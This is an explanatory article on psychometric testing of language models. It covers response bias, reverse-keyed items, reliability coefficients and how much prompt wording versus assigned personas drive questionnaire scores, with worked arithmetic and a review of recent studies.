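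The bias also raises the reliability coefficients. It is constant for each model, so the analysis counts it as part of the variance between models, which is treated as signal. In the invented caution study with a coefficient of 0.86, the variance between models was 0.10. If 0.08 of that came from some models picking high numbers more readily than others, the coefficient would still be 0.86.

For the same reason, repeatable scores are weak evidence of a trait. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine recent models, five times each in Chinese and in English. Software identified the model from its answers in more than 80 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for guessing. The models clearly differ in some lasting way, but a model that habitually answers "4" would be just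 as easy to recognize.

### Items that point in opposite directions

Reverse-keyed items can separate a trait from a steady response bias. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed, because agreement indicates more neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, because agreement indicates less. A neurotic respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who tends to agree regardless of content agrees with both.

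Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, put this into an equation:

response = m + k × (trait − m) + bias + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, and k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves two means:

forward mean = trait + bias

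reverse mean = 2m − trait + bias

The bias has the same sign in both means and the trait has opposite signs. Subtracting one mean from the other therefore cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

trait = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

A model might have a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.8 on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Its trait estimate is then 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0. A researcher who used only the forward items would report 4.2 and call the model neurotic, while one who used only the reverse items would report 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, after flipping the answers as test scoring requires, and call the same model calm.

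Most questionnaires mix forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and the score is the average of all answers after the reverse-keyed ones are flipped. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is trait + (1 − 2p) × bias. The bias cancels out when half the items are reverse-keyed. If only a quarter are, half of the bias remains, and the model in the example scores 3.7.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had earlier used a closely related measure in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They subtracted the average of the flipped reverse items from the average of the forward items, which gives twice the bias. The difference was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so GPT-4's answers were 0.3 points too high and the other two models' answers were 0.75 points too high. In a sample of more than a million people, the average difference was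 close to zero.

### The share of variance due to bias

The correlation between forward and reverse means across several models shows whether the models differ mainly in the trait or in the bias. It is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because a model with a high forward mean then has a low reverse mean, and positive if they differ mainly in the bias, because a model's two means are then both high or both low.

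The correlation also gives the size of each part. If trait and bias are independent and the noise has averaged out, the variance of each mean is the trait variance plus the bias variance. The covariance of the two means is the bias variance minus the trait variance. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

correlation = (bias variance − trait variance) / (bias variance + trait variance)

and solving for the bias gives

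bias share = bias variance / (bias variance + trait variance) = (1 + correlation) / 2

A correlation of −1 means the models differ only in the trait, 0 means trait and bias contribute equally to the differences between models, and +1 means the models differ only in bias. Remaining noise pulls the correlation towards 0 and the bias share towards one half, so noise can't explain a bias share far above one half.

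A mixed model can estimate the same two variances. The researcher leaves the reverse-keyed answers unflipped, codes the keying as +1 or −1 and adds the term `(1 + key | model)`. The intercept variance is then the bias variance, and the slope variance is the trait variance. This version can also include terms for items, prompt variants and repeats.

Meyer and colleagues applied the correlation test to 56 models. Forty-six had open weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Grok. Each model answered the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO-300, a Big Five questionnaire, with a fresh conversation for each item. Between 40 and 60 percent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They also used archived answers to the same questionnaire from 20,993 people.

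| Trait | All 56 models | Without five constant responders | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

These correlations imply a bias share of 81 to 90 percent for the models and 9 to 16 percent for people. Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items, which raises the models' share. Without those five, the formula still gives about 78 to 87 percent.

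The share of variance due to bias can be high because the models have large biases or because they hardly differ in the trait. If the trait variance were 0.01 and the bias variance 0.04, the share would be 80 percent, although a typical bias would be only 0.2 points. The share describes differences between models, so a trait level common to all of them doesn't affect it. Researchers should therefore report both variances as well as the share.

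In these data, both reasons seem to apply. The models' trait estimates lie close together near the midpoint, while people's are widely spread. Many of the biases are also large. Across the questionnaires and tasks that allow a comparison, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person.

The figure for the average person understates how biased individual people are, because averaging over thousands of respondents cancels the biases of those who tend to agree against the biases of those who tend to disagree. The models' biases don't cancel in this way because each model is assessed individually. Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with individual people, although noise in each person's answers inflates the estimates of their biases. In this comparison, the typical proprietary model has about as much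 bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion.

Larger models are not reliably less biased. Among the open-weight models, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 and was not statistically significant for any trait.

### Why bias looks like consistency

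Cronbach's alpha is high when answers to different items go up and down together. Either a shared trait or a shared response bias can cause this. After the researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers, the covariance between two items is the trait variance plus the bias variance if the items have the same keying, and the trait variance minus the bias variance if they have opposite keying. Bias therefore raises alpha on a test with only forward-keyed items and lowers it on a balanced one.

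The next table shows the effect for two invented groups that take a ten-item test. In both groups, each answer has a variance of 1.0, of which 0.55 is noise. The remaining 0.45 is split into 0.40 for bias and 0.05 for the trait in the first group, and 0.05 for bias and 0.40 for the trait in the second.

| Reverse-keyed items | Alpha, mostly bias | Alpha, mostly trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
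| 2 of 10 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

With forward-keyed items only, alpha is the same for both groups. With balanced items, it falls almost to zero in the first group and barely changes in the second. Alpha can become negative because a balanced test of ten items has 25 pairs with opposite keying and 20 with the same keying.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 instruments, which are scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five came from the personality questionnaire. The other 24 measure willingness to take risks, and 1,507 people had completed them for an earlier study. Some of these are questionnaires, and others ask the respondent to choose between gambles. Gambles can be reverse-keyed by labeling the risky option "B" in some problems and "A" in others. If the risky option were always "B", a model that always picked "B" would look like a consistent risk-taker.

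Across instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation among items was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as good evidence of a trait. On balanced instruments, the models' average correlation among items was near zero, and on one task alpha fell to −0.52. People's answers stayed consistent on these instruments.

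The 29 instruments differ in content as well as keying, so the −0.95 alone doesn't prove that keying is the cause. The personality results are stronger evidence because their forward and reverse items belong to the same scale. In one of the gambling tasks, the keying coincides with whether the gamble involves gains or losses, so a model that takes more risks to avoid losses than to make gains would seem to favor a label.

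The decline in consistency held under all ten conditions that Meyer and colleagues tried, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. The conditions varied whether the model saw the earlier items, whether the researchers used its generated answer or the option probabilities, and whether the options were in the usual order. Splitting the models at 7.5 billion parameters changed the correlation by at most 0.09. Many reverse-keyed items contain a "not", which the models might have misread, so the researchers also removed those items from the personality analysis. This changed the forward–reverse correlations by only −0.03 to +0.08.

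### Which habits reverse keying can detect

The three models that Sühr and colleagues tested all agreed too much, but among the 56 newer models, some lean towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. A correction that assumes every model agrees too much would therefore make some scores worse. A bias measured on one questionnaire is also an unreliable basis for correcting scores on another test, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more stable within a questionnaire than between questionnaires and tasks.

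It can be hard to tell whether a model favours a particular word or the position that word expresses. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts, wording the questions in several ways. A neutral version offered two answers, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

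The published counts fit better with an inclination to disagree with the suggested answer, whether that takes a "yes" or a "no". In English, GPT-4o rejected the suggested answer 1,265 times when the question was neutral, 1,977 times when asked whether it agreed, and 1,918 times when asked whether it disagreed, where rejecting it required a "yes". The other four models also rejected the suggestion more often under both of these questions than under the neutral one. Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing "no" answers to the "disagree" question, which accept the suggestion, with neutral answers that reject it. However, the neutral question listed the suggested answer first, so a preference for the first option would produce the same difference even if the models were not inclined to disagree.

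Researchers can separate such habits from traits by varying the answer format. Shuffling the options, as Yu and colleagues did, turns a preference for the first position into noise. Meyer and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, reversing the scale for half the items, so that 5 sometimes means "strongly disagree". This would expose a preference for high numbers without requiring new items. It would not expose a tendency to agree, because a model that always agrees would pick whichever number means "agree". Detecting that tendency requires reverse-keyed items.

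Neither method removes the tendency to give socially approved answers. A respondent who wants to look good will agree with "I keep my promises" and disagree with "I often lie", just as an honest person would. The tendency therefore ends up in the trait estimate, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that GPT-4's Big Five scores moved in the desirable direction when the model could infer that it was taking a personality test. They moved by 0.81 points with the usual items and by 0.38 points when every item was reverse-keyed.

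The two formulas also do not detect a preference for the middle of the scale. A model that answers "3" to everything gets a trait estimate of 3 and a bias of 0, just like a model that really is moderate. Looking at the individual answers helps, since a moderate model would probably not give the same number 300 times.

### How far the result reaches

Meyer and colleagues took every answer at temperature zero, which can exaggerate a bias. Suppose a model gives "4" a probability of 0.4, and "3" and "2" a probability of 0.3 each, on every item. Its average answer would be 3.1, but at temperature zero it always answers "4", so its bias from the midpoint of 3 grows from 0.1 to 1.0. The conditions that used option probabilities partly address this problem, but they cover only the open-weight models.

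The main analysis also used a single default prompt, and none of the ten conditions reworded the instructions. If a model's preference for high numbers changes with the wording of the instructions, it is an interaction between model and prompt, and averaging over prompts would reduce it. Some of the 81 to 90 percent may therefore be wording noise. To find out, researchers would need to give the questionnaire with several sets of instructions, calculate the bias under each, and count only the part that stays the same under all of them as steady bias.

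Meyer and colleagues included only ten proprietary models, the kind most people use, and treat the results for these models as descriptive. The correlations between forward and reverse means were weaker for these models than for the open-weight ones but still outside the negative range typical of people. All ten answered in April and May 2026, so the results don't cover later releases.

The questionnaires themselves may also be at fault. Items such as "I like to go to parties" make little sense for a language model, and a model that can't apply an item to itself may give a habitual answer. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 240 statements about things models do, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". About half were reverse-keyed. Twenty-five models rated each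 statement 30 times at a temperature of 1. The final questionnaire has five scales with alphas of at least 0.93, and forward and reverse items differ by at most 0.22 points within a scale. Since this difference is twice the bias, the average bias would be at most 0.11 points.

This is a much better result than the human questionnaires gave, but the method makes a good result more likely. Contreras kept the 100 statements that best fitted into five groups, and reversed answers based on each statement's correlation with its group rather than its intended keying. Two of the five scales kept few reverse-keyed statements, so he can't separate trait from bias in those. If the 0.22 is an average over models, positive and negative biases may also have canceled out. The original keying of all 240 statements is known, so the forward–reverse correlation across the 25 models would be a stricter test.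 A scale that passed it would still have to predict behavior, and four of these five did not.

### Reliable scores from assigned personas

The best-known evidence that personality can be measured in language models comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers tested 18 models and concluded that personality scores were reliable and valid for some of them, mainly large models trained to follow instructions.

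Each model took the tests 1,250 times, once for each combination of 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five answer formats. The researchers told the model to respond in line with the biography. The biographies contain lines such as "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli" and "I'm allergic to peanuts". The tests were the IPIP-NEO-300, a second Big Five questionnaire with 44 items and 11 others. For each model, the researchers calculated the usual statistics as though the 1,250 combinations were 1,250 people.

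For Flan-PaLM 62B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, the reliability coefficients were mostly in the mid to high 0.90s. The version without this training had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67. For GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90. A valid test should also show weaker correlations between different traits, and the researchers required an average gap of at least 0.40, which five of the 18 models reached.

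A preference for high numbers can't explain these coefficients. Meyer and colleagues used the same 300-item questionnaire, and its keying is nearly balanced, so this bias would have lowered alpha. The answers must have varied with the meaning of the items.

However, each coefficient uses the answers of only one model, so this variation came from the biographies, the introductions and the answer formats, not from differences between models. The coefficients show that GPT-4o answers consistently as one character and differently as another. They don't show that GPT-4o differs from Llama 2 in agreeableness, or that it has a stable level of agreeableness without an assigned character. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Serapio-García and colleagues compared personas within a model, while Meyer and colleagues compared models without personas.

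Sühr and colleagues offer another reason to think the personas supplied the variation. When they gave models a Big Five questionnaire without personas, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis, the standard method for checking whether items group into traits. With 100 personas, the answers varied enough, but the items failed to group into the five traits as they do in people in any of the three models.

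High reliability across personas may also come from exaggeration. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared models playing survey respondents with real people and found that alpha was higher for the models in 79 percent of the comparisons. It attributes this mainly to the models' narrow range of answers. That can't be the whole reason, because halving every respondent's distance from the average leaves all the correlations, and therefore alpha, unchanged. The paper also argues, more convincingly, that a model treats a persona as one coherent direction and applies it even where people's answers would vary from item to item.

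Serapio-García and colleagues also told models to show a trait at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. For Flan-PaLM 540B, the typical score moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4. The models then wrote social media posts in character, and software rated the personality expressed in the posts. Test scores and ratings correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in people. But the same instruction produced both the test answers and the posts, so the correlation shows that models follow the instruction consistently across the two tasks.

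This is the right evidence for a claim about a persona. A steady bias is also less of a problem for such a claim, because subtracting the model's default score from its score under the persona cancels the bias if the persona doesn't change it. A claim about the model's own trait requires the forward–reverse test on the model's default answers.

### Individuality in word ratings

Failing that test on human questionnaires doesn't mean that all differences between models are superficial. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for differences that a general response bias couldn't produce. They asked ten open-weight models to rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete, exciting, funny or masculine each word is. Every model rated every word five times on each scale at a temperature of 1, for a total of about 74.9 million ratings. They then divided the variance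 on each scale into four parts:

rating = average + word + model + model×word + repeat

On average, 32.1 percent of the variance came from words that all the models rated high or low. Another 16.9 percent came from the interaction between model and word. That share ranged from 4.8 percent for ratings of how positive a word is to 34.0 percent for ratings of its association with men or women.

Kriegmair and Wulff interpret the interaction as individuality because their analysis separates it from the other sources of variation. The model effect captures a tendency to give high ratings to everything, and the repeats capture random variation. The interaction captures the remaining differences. For example, one model might rate "wedding" as unusually exciting, while another does the same for "engine". To check that chance wasn't responsible, they simulated ratings with no interaction and analyzed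 them in the same way. The interaction estimated from the simulated ratings was always below 0.033 percent of the variance.

They also tested whether a model's unusual ratings form a pattern across scales. They predicted each model's deviations on one scale from its own deviations on the other 13, and then from those of other models. Its own deviations predicted 1.74 to 3.43 times as much of the variance as other models' deviations did. This comparison matters because some response habits also create an interaction. A model that prefers extreme ratings will rate exciting words higher than other models do and calm words lower. But these deviations would follow the consensus about each word, so the deviations of other models with habits of this kind could predict them about equally well.

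Kriegmair and Wulff, like Mischel and Shoda, count as individuality what a study of broad traits would count as error. They call the model effect "bias", though such a study would treat it as the signal. The 16.9 percent therefore can't support a claim that one model is more cautious or agreeable than another overall. The data also don't show that the model effect is only bias. A model that rates all words as closely related to morality may favor high numbers, or it may associate more things with morality. Most of the scales have no reverse-keyed version that could show which explanation is right.

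The interaction may also include effects of prompt wording. The study's appendix gives one prompt template for each scale, except that the positivity scale combines two questions. With one template, the analysis can't distinguish individuality from the template's effect on one model's ratings of particular words. The simulation can't separate them either, because it rules out chance but not a real effect of the template.

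The template for excitement shows how this could happen. Its scale runs from 1 for "excited" to 9 for "calm", although people usually expect a higher number to mean more excitement. If a model reverses the scale for some words, its ratings of them will seem to reflect an unusual view. The interaction for this scale was 22.6 percent, the second largest of the 14. Testing a template that runs in the opposite direction would show how much of that comes from confusion about the scale.

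A quirk of one template can't explain why deviations on different scales are correlated. But most of the templates start in nearly the same way, by announcing a psychology experiment, and all of them require an answer that is only a number. A model's reaction to this shared format could affect its answers across scales.

Separating the effect of prompt wording from a model's individuality would not require more data than Kriegmair and Wulff collected. Testing only 1,000 words with ten templates for each scale would take 7 million ratings, less than a tenth of their total. If a model's unusual ratings of particular words were the same under all ten templates, prompt wording could not explain them.

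## Comparing the effect of the trait with the effect of the wording

If a model's answers stay the same under ten templates, wording doesn't explain them, but they still may not reflect a trait. For example, five models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number for every item, so they would pass any test of prompt stability.

A capable model can also give stable scores that don't measure the trait. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 sets of 471 personas, each with a stated level of cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a first intuition before answering. The personas then took two short tests made of trick questions. One question is how much dirt there is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people answer 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. Sonnet 4.6 got every question right for every persona,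 however unreflective, whether the prompt described the traits in numbers or in words. Fewer than one in ten people got them all right. Neither the prompt format nor the persona affected the model's scores, so they show only that Sonnet 4.6 can answer the questions.

A researcher can expose this problem by varying both something that should change the score and something that shouldn't. Suppose a caution test includes a question about using a kitchen knife. An adult asks it in one version and a six-year-old asks it in the other, and each version has two wordings. The scores in this table are invented.

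| Model | Adult, wording 1 | Adult, wording 2 | Child, wording 1 | Child, wording 2 | Effect of the child | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Model B's score is the steadiest, but there is no evidence here that it is related to risk. Model A's score changes mainly with the danger, and model C's mainly with the phrasing. Because the design is crossed, both effects are in points on the same scale, and the researcher can compare them directly.

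A change also can't lower a rate that is already zero. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B committed no violations in 27,000 trials with morally irrelevant changes to a scenario, so these trials alone can't distinguish a firm principle from a habit of refusing anything that looks like the scenario.

### 625 prompts for each persona

Most studies of this kind vary the persona as the change that should affect the model's answers. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) took five personas from a public collection of fictional Americans, including Antonia Crockett, 28, a "tech-savvy DIY enthusiast" who likes street photography and yoga and puts off looking at her finances. The study also used five versions of each of four components that should not affect the answers: the wording of the persona, the task instruction,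 the wording of the item, and the symbols for the answer options (such as 1–5, A–E or I–V).

Combining all the versions gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts for each persona, or 3,125 for each item. Schwager and colleagues ran them all for the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory and for the items of the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They tested 13 open-weight models from the Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma families, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and were run with reasoning switched off. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each of the five options instead of sampling answers, so the data contain no sampling noise.

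To compare two such sets of probabilities, they used the Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest amount of work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the probability moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves. On a five-point scale, the calculation uses running totals:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, prompt 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
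| Probabilities, prompt 2 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Running total, prompt 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Running total, prompt 2 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The differences add up to 0.70, so the distance is 0.7 of a step. The average answer also rises by 0.7, from 3.0 to 3.7, because all the movement is upwards. The two measures can differ, though. A model that answers 1 half the time and 5 half the time has the same average as one that always answers 3, but the distance between them is 2.

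For the same persona and Big Five item, the average distance between the answers to two prompts ranged from 0.50 for Ministral-3-3B to 1.05 for Qwen3-0.6B. It was 0.58 for Qwen3-14B and 0.59 for Ministral-3-14B, the two largest models. Switching between supposedly equivalent prompts therefore moved the answers by half a step or more on average. Whether that is a lot depends on how far changing the persona moved the answers.

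### The artifact share

Schwager and colleagues answer this with a version of the analysis of variance that works on distances:

total variation = sum of squared distances between all pairs of prompts / number of prompts

They calculate the same quantity for each of the five personas, using only pairs of prompts with that persona, and add up the results. The persona's share of the total variation is the fraction by which this sum is smaller than the total. They calculate the other components' shares the same way.

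To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose there are two personas and two instructions, and the model always gives a single answer to each prompt. The distance between two prompts is then the difference between their answers.

| | Instruction A | Instruction B |
|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Persona 2 | 4 | 5 |

The six squared distances add up to 20, and dividing by four prompts gives a total of 5. Within each persona the answers are one step apart, which leaves 1²/2 + 1²/2 = 1, so the persona explains (5 − 1)/5 = 80 percent. Within each instruction they are two steps apart, which leaves 2²/2 + 2²/2 = 4, so the instruction explains 20 percent. The artifact share is then

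artifact share = wording components' shares / (wording components' shares + persona's share)

which is 20 percent here. Above 50 percent, the wording components together explain more than the persona.

In almost all the models, changing the task instruction and the option symbols moved answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. The Qwen models were especially sensitive to instructions and the Llama models to symbols. In the smallest models of both families, the persona explained almost none of the variance in answers. Llama-3.2-1B also hardly reacted to some other components, which Schwager and colleagues interpret as a failure to process them rather than as robustness. The persona's share of the variance grew with model size, but even at 14 billion parameters the artifact share exceeded 50 percent on some Big Five items. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item had an artifact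 share of 80 to 100 percent in most models.

Some of the instruction effect may be legitimate. Only one of the five instructions tells the model to "respond in a way that matches your description", which is a reason to follow the persona more closely. The effect of the option symbols is harder to justify, since "B" and "2" mean the same thing when the prompt defines them.

Schwager and colleagues scored option probabilities rather than written answers, and this rigid scoring could also contribute. Most of the models put 10 to 15 percent of their probability outside the five options, and the larger Ministral models put over 30 percent there. But Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B put about 2 percent or less there, and prompts still moved their answers by about 0.6 of a step, so failing to follow the format can't be the main cause in those two models. Schwager and colleagues leave open whether artifacts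 would be as large in written answers.

### What the 50 percent line means

The 50 percent line is somewhat arbitrary because it compares one persona component with the sum of four wording components. If the persona explained 30 percent of the variation and each wording component explained 8 percent, the artifact share would be 32/62, or 52 percent, even though the persona would explain almost four times as much as any single wording component. If all five components explained the same amount, the share would be 80 percent. The sum is still relevant to a researcher who plans to use one prompt, since that prompt fixes all four wording components at once. But artifact shares aren't comparable between studies that vary different numbers of wording components.

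The artifact share also leaves out interactions. Suppose persona 2 in the small example answered 5 under instruction A and 4 under instruction B. Changing the instruction would still move every answer by one point, but in opposite directions for the two personas. The instruction's share would therefore fall from 20 percent to zero, and so would the artifact share. Schwager and colleagues report that interactions account for much of the variation in their data. All differences between answers from the same persona to the same item come from the prompt, so whatever the persona doesn't explain is some effect of wording. This makes one minus the persona's share the more complete measure.

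The artifact share indicates how much a persona's absolute score, such as 4.2, depends on the wording, but it is little help in judging whether the ranking of personas does. A shift common to all five personas adds to the share without changing their order, and an interaction between persona and wording can reverse the order without adding to the share.

It also applies to single items. Antonia Crockett's description, for instance, gives little indication of whether she tends to be rude. If all five personas give the same sensible answer to such an item, the persona's share of the variance is low even in a good model. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may have too little to do with the traits. The Short Dark Triad results look like an example, since hobbies and bank balances reveal little about psychopathy.

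### Personas that state the answer

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, found almost the opposite balance. In December 2025 they told seven models to play an adult with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. They wrote each persona in three formats and ran every combination 50 times. In each run, the model played the persona while answering a 12-item ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The models were much larger than those in Schwager and colleagues' study and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B.

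The persona explained 92.3 percent of the variance, the format of the prompt 0.5 percent and the choice of model 0.3 percent. The analysis did not assign the remaining 6.8 percent to any of them. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also had three language models rate stories that the personas wrote about their working day. In those ratings, the persona explained 89.5 percent of the variance and the format 0.6 percent.

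The personas nearly state the answers to the questionnaire. The high persona "frequently" struggles to pay attention, misses deadlines and interrupts people, and one of the formats sets its inattention at 6 out of 7. The average scores for the low, moderate and high personas were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0, a range of more than three quarters of the scale. With differences that large, almost any effect of wording will look small as a percentage.

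In points, the effect of wording is easy to see:

| Persona | Numerical ratings | Text | Paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.85 | 1.78 | 1.03 |
| Moderate | 15.1 | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 30.1 | 28.2 | 28.6 |

Changing the format shifts the moderate persona's score by as much as 6 points. The numerical format gives the moderate persona its lowest score but the high persona its highest, so the gap between them is 15.0 points with numbers and 7.1 with text. The variance model has no term for this interaction between persona and format, so it falls in the remainder instead of in the 0.5 percent. In the averages above, the interaction's sum of squares is about four times that of the format effect common to all personas.

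Part of the difference comes from a change in meaning. For the moderate persona, the numerical format describes "mild levels" of symptoms that cause "only minor disruption", while the text lists forgotten appointments and missed deadlines. The paraphrased text is a fairer test of wording alone, and it changed the three personas' scores by only 0.4 to 1.8 points.

The 0.3 percent for the choice of model means that the models follow these instructions to a similar degree. It doesn't show that they are alike without them. When Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gave no persona, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 7.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 17.9. They didn't vary the prompt in that condition, so the study offers no evidence on how much wording affects the models' default answers.

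### Police officers who resemble each other

In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a far smaller effect of personas. They used situational judgment tests, which describe a situation and list possible actions. For example, an officer might find the door of a closed shop forced open and have to decide whether to wait for backup. Each of the six actions represents one trait of HEXACO, a personality model that adds honesty-humility to five traits similar to the Big Five. The personas were fictional police officers, each with a detailed biography and one of eight styles, such as the "Tough Cop" or the "Reciprocator". Most of the results come from Gemma-3-4b, a small open model.

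The scenario explained 38.9 percent of the variance in the answers and the persona 3.75 percent, leaving 57.3 percent unexplained. Each scenario is a different item, so the 38.9 percent reflects differences in content rather than wording. Some situations call for following procedure and others for honesty, whoever the officer is. The analysis has no factor for wording. The unexplained variance includes the interaction between persona and scenario, which a trait theory would predict, so Yost and colleagues call their persona share a lower bound.

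Even the 3.75 percent depends on the arbitrary order in which the actions are numbered. Yost and colleagues numbered the six actions from 0 to 5 in alphabetical order of the traits, from agreeableness to openness, and the variance shares appear to treat these labels as quantities. With the average choice rates they publish for the personas, that numbering gives a variance of 2.37, close to the total of 2.40 they report. An officer's switch from the agreeable action to the open one would then count 25 times as much as a switch from the agreeable action to the conscientious one. A different order would give different shares. Analyzing each action separately, coded as chosen or not chosen, would avoid this problem.

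A score can also be reliable when persona explains only a small share of the variance in single answers. If the numbers did measure a trait, averaging over 150 scenarios would reduce the noise to 57.3/150 = 0.4 percent, compared with 3.75 percent signal, which gives a reliability coefficient of about 0.91. The personas may therefore differ consistently.

### Why the three results differ

The main reason is probably how far apart the personas are. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues placed their personas at opposite ends of the trait that the questionnaire measures. Schwager and colleagues used hobbies and habits that relate only indirectly to the traits, and all of Yost and colleagues' personas share a profession with strict rules.

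The studies also varied different parts of the prompt. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues changed only the persona description. They kept the instructions and option symbols fixed, although these accounted for most of the effect of wording in Schwager and colleagues' models. Rewording the persona had little effect in either study. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) likewise finds that paraphrasing persona descriptions hardly changes the average distance between personas in Qwen models with 8 and 72 billion parameters.

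The model matters as well, but these studies can't show how much, because the large models were also the ones given extreme personas. Running Schwager and colleagues' full set of prompts on large models, once with their personas and once with the ADHD personas, would separate the effect of the model from that of the persona. The effect of the model is clearer when different models do the same task. In *When Do LLM Personas Support Visualization Design?* (2026), language models playing personas chose colors for various concepts. The persona explained on average 23 percent of the variance in hue for GPT-4.1-mini, 5 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 3 percent for GPT-5-mini, so a newer model doesn't always follow a persona more closely.

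### How to raise or lower a share

A researcher can make the trait look dominant by choosing extreme personas. Removing the low persona from the ADHD study raises wording's share of the variance in average scores, including the interaction, from 1.8 to 11.3 percent, even though the remaining scores are unchanged. If the personas were a tenth as far apart, the variance between them would be a hundredth as large. The artifact share would then rise from 0.5 to 35 percent, assuming the effect of the format stayed the same.

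Mild rewordings, like extreme personas, make the trait's effect look larger relative to the effect of the wording. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of 285 questions once, and two judges kept only the 262 rewrites that preserved the meaning, the constraints of the task and natural English. These rewrites produced no statistically reliable change in any of four models, but the paper cautions that this result doesn't cover arbitrary rewording. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* shows how much the choice of rewording can matter. In the four models that committed violations, changing incidental details such as a manager's name had a weak to moderate effect on the verdicts (0.11 to 0.16 on a scale of association from 0 to 1), while rewriting the sentences had a strong effect (above 0.53).

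The share of variance attributed to wording can also be too high because the prompt variants differ in meaning, as some of Haase and colleagues' creativity prompts did. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) used language models to rate how much AI could assist with work tasks, and attributes 22 percent of the variance to prompts and 14 percent to tasks. But one of its four prompts was about how resistant a task is to AI, which is the opposite question, and another was about a counterfactual change in value.

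The size of the trait change therefore needs a justification, and the best one depends on the claim. If a study is about simulating people, the personas should differ about as much as real people do. Weatherhead and colleagues did this by building one set of personas from the questionnaire scores of 471 participants. If a study claims that one model is 0.3 points more cautious than another, it should compare the 0.3 points with how much that difference changes when the prompts are reworded. If both models move by 2 points when told to be reckless, the test can register caution, but the 0.3-point difference could still be due to wording.

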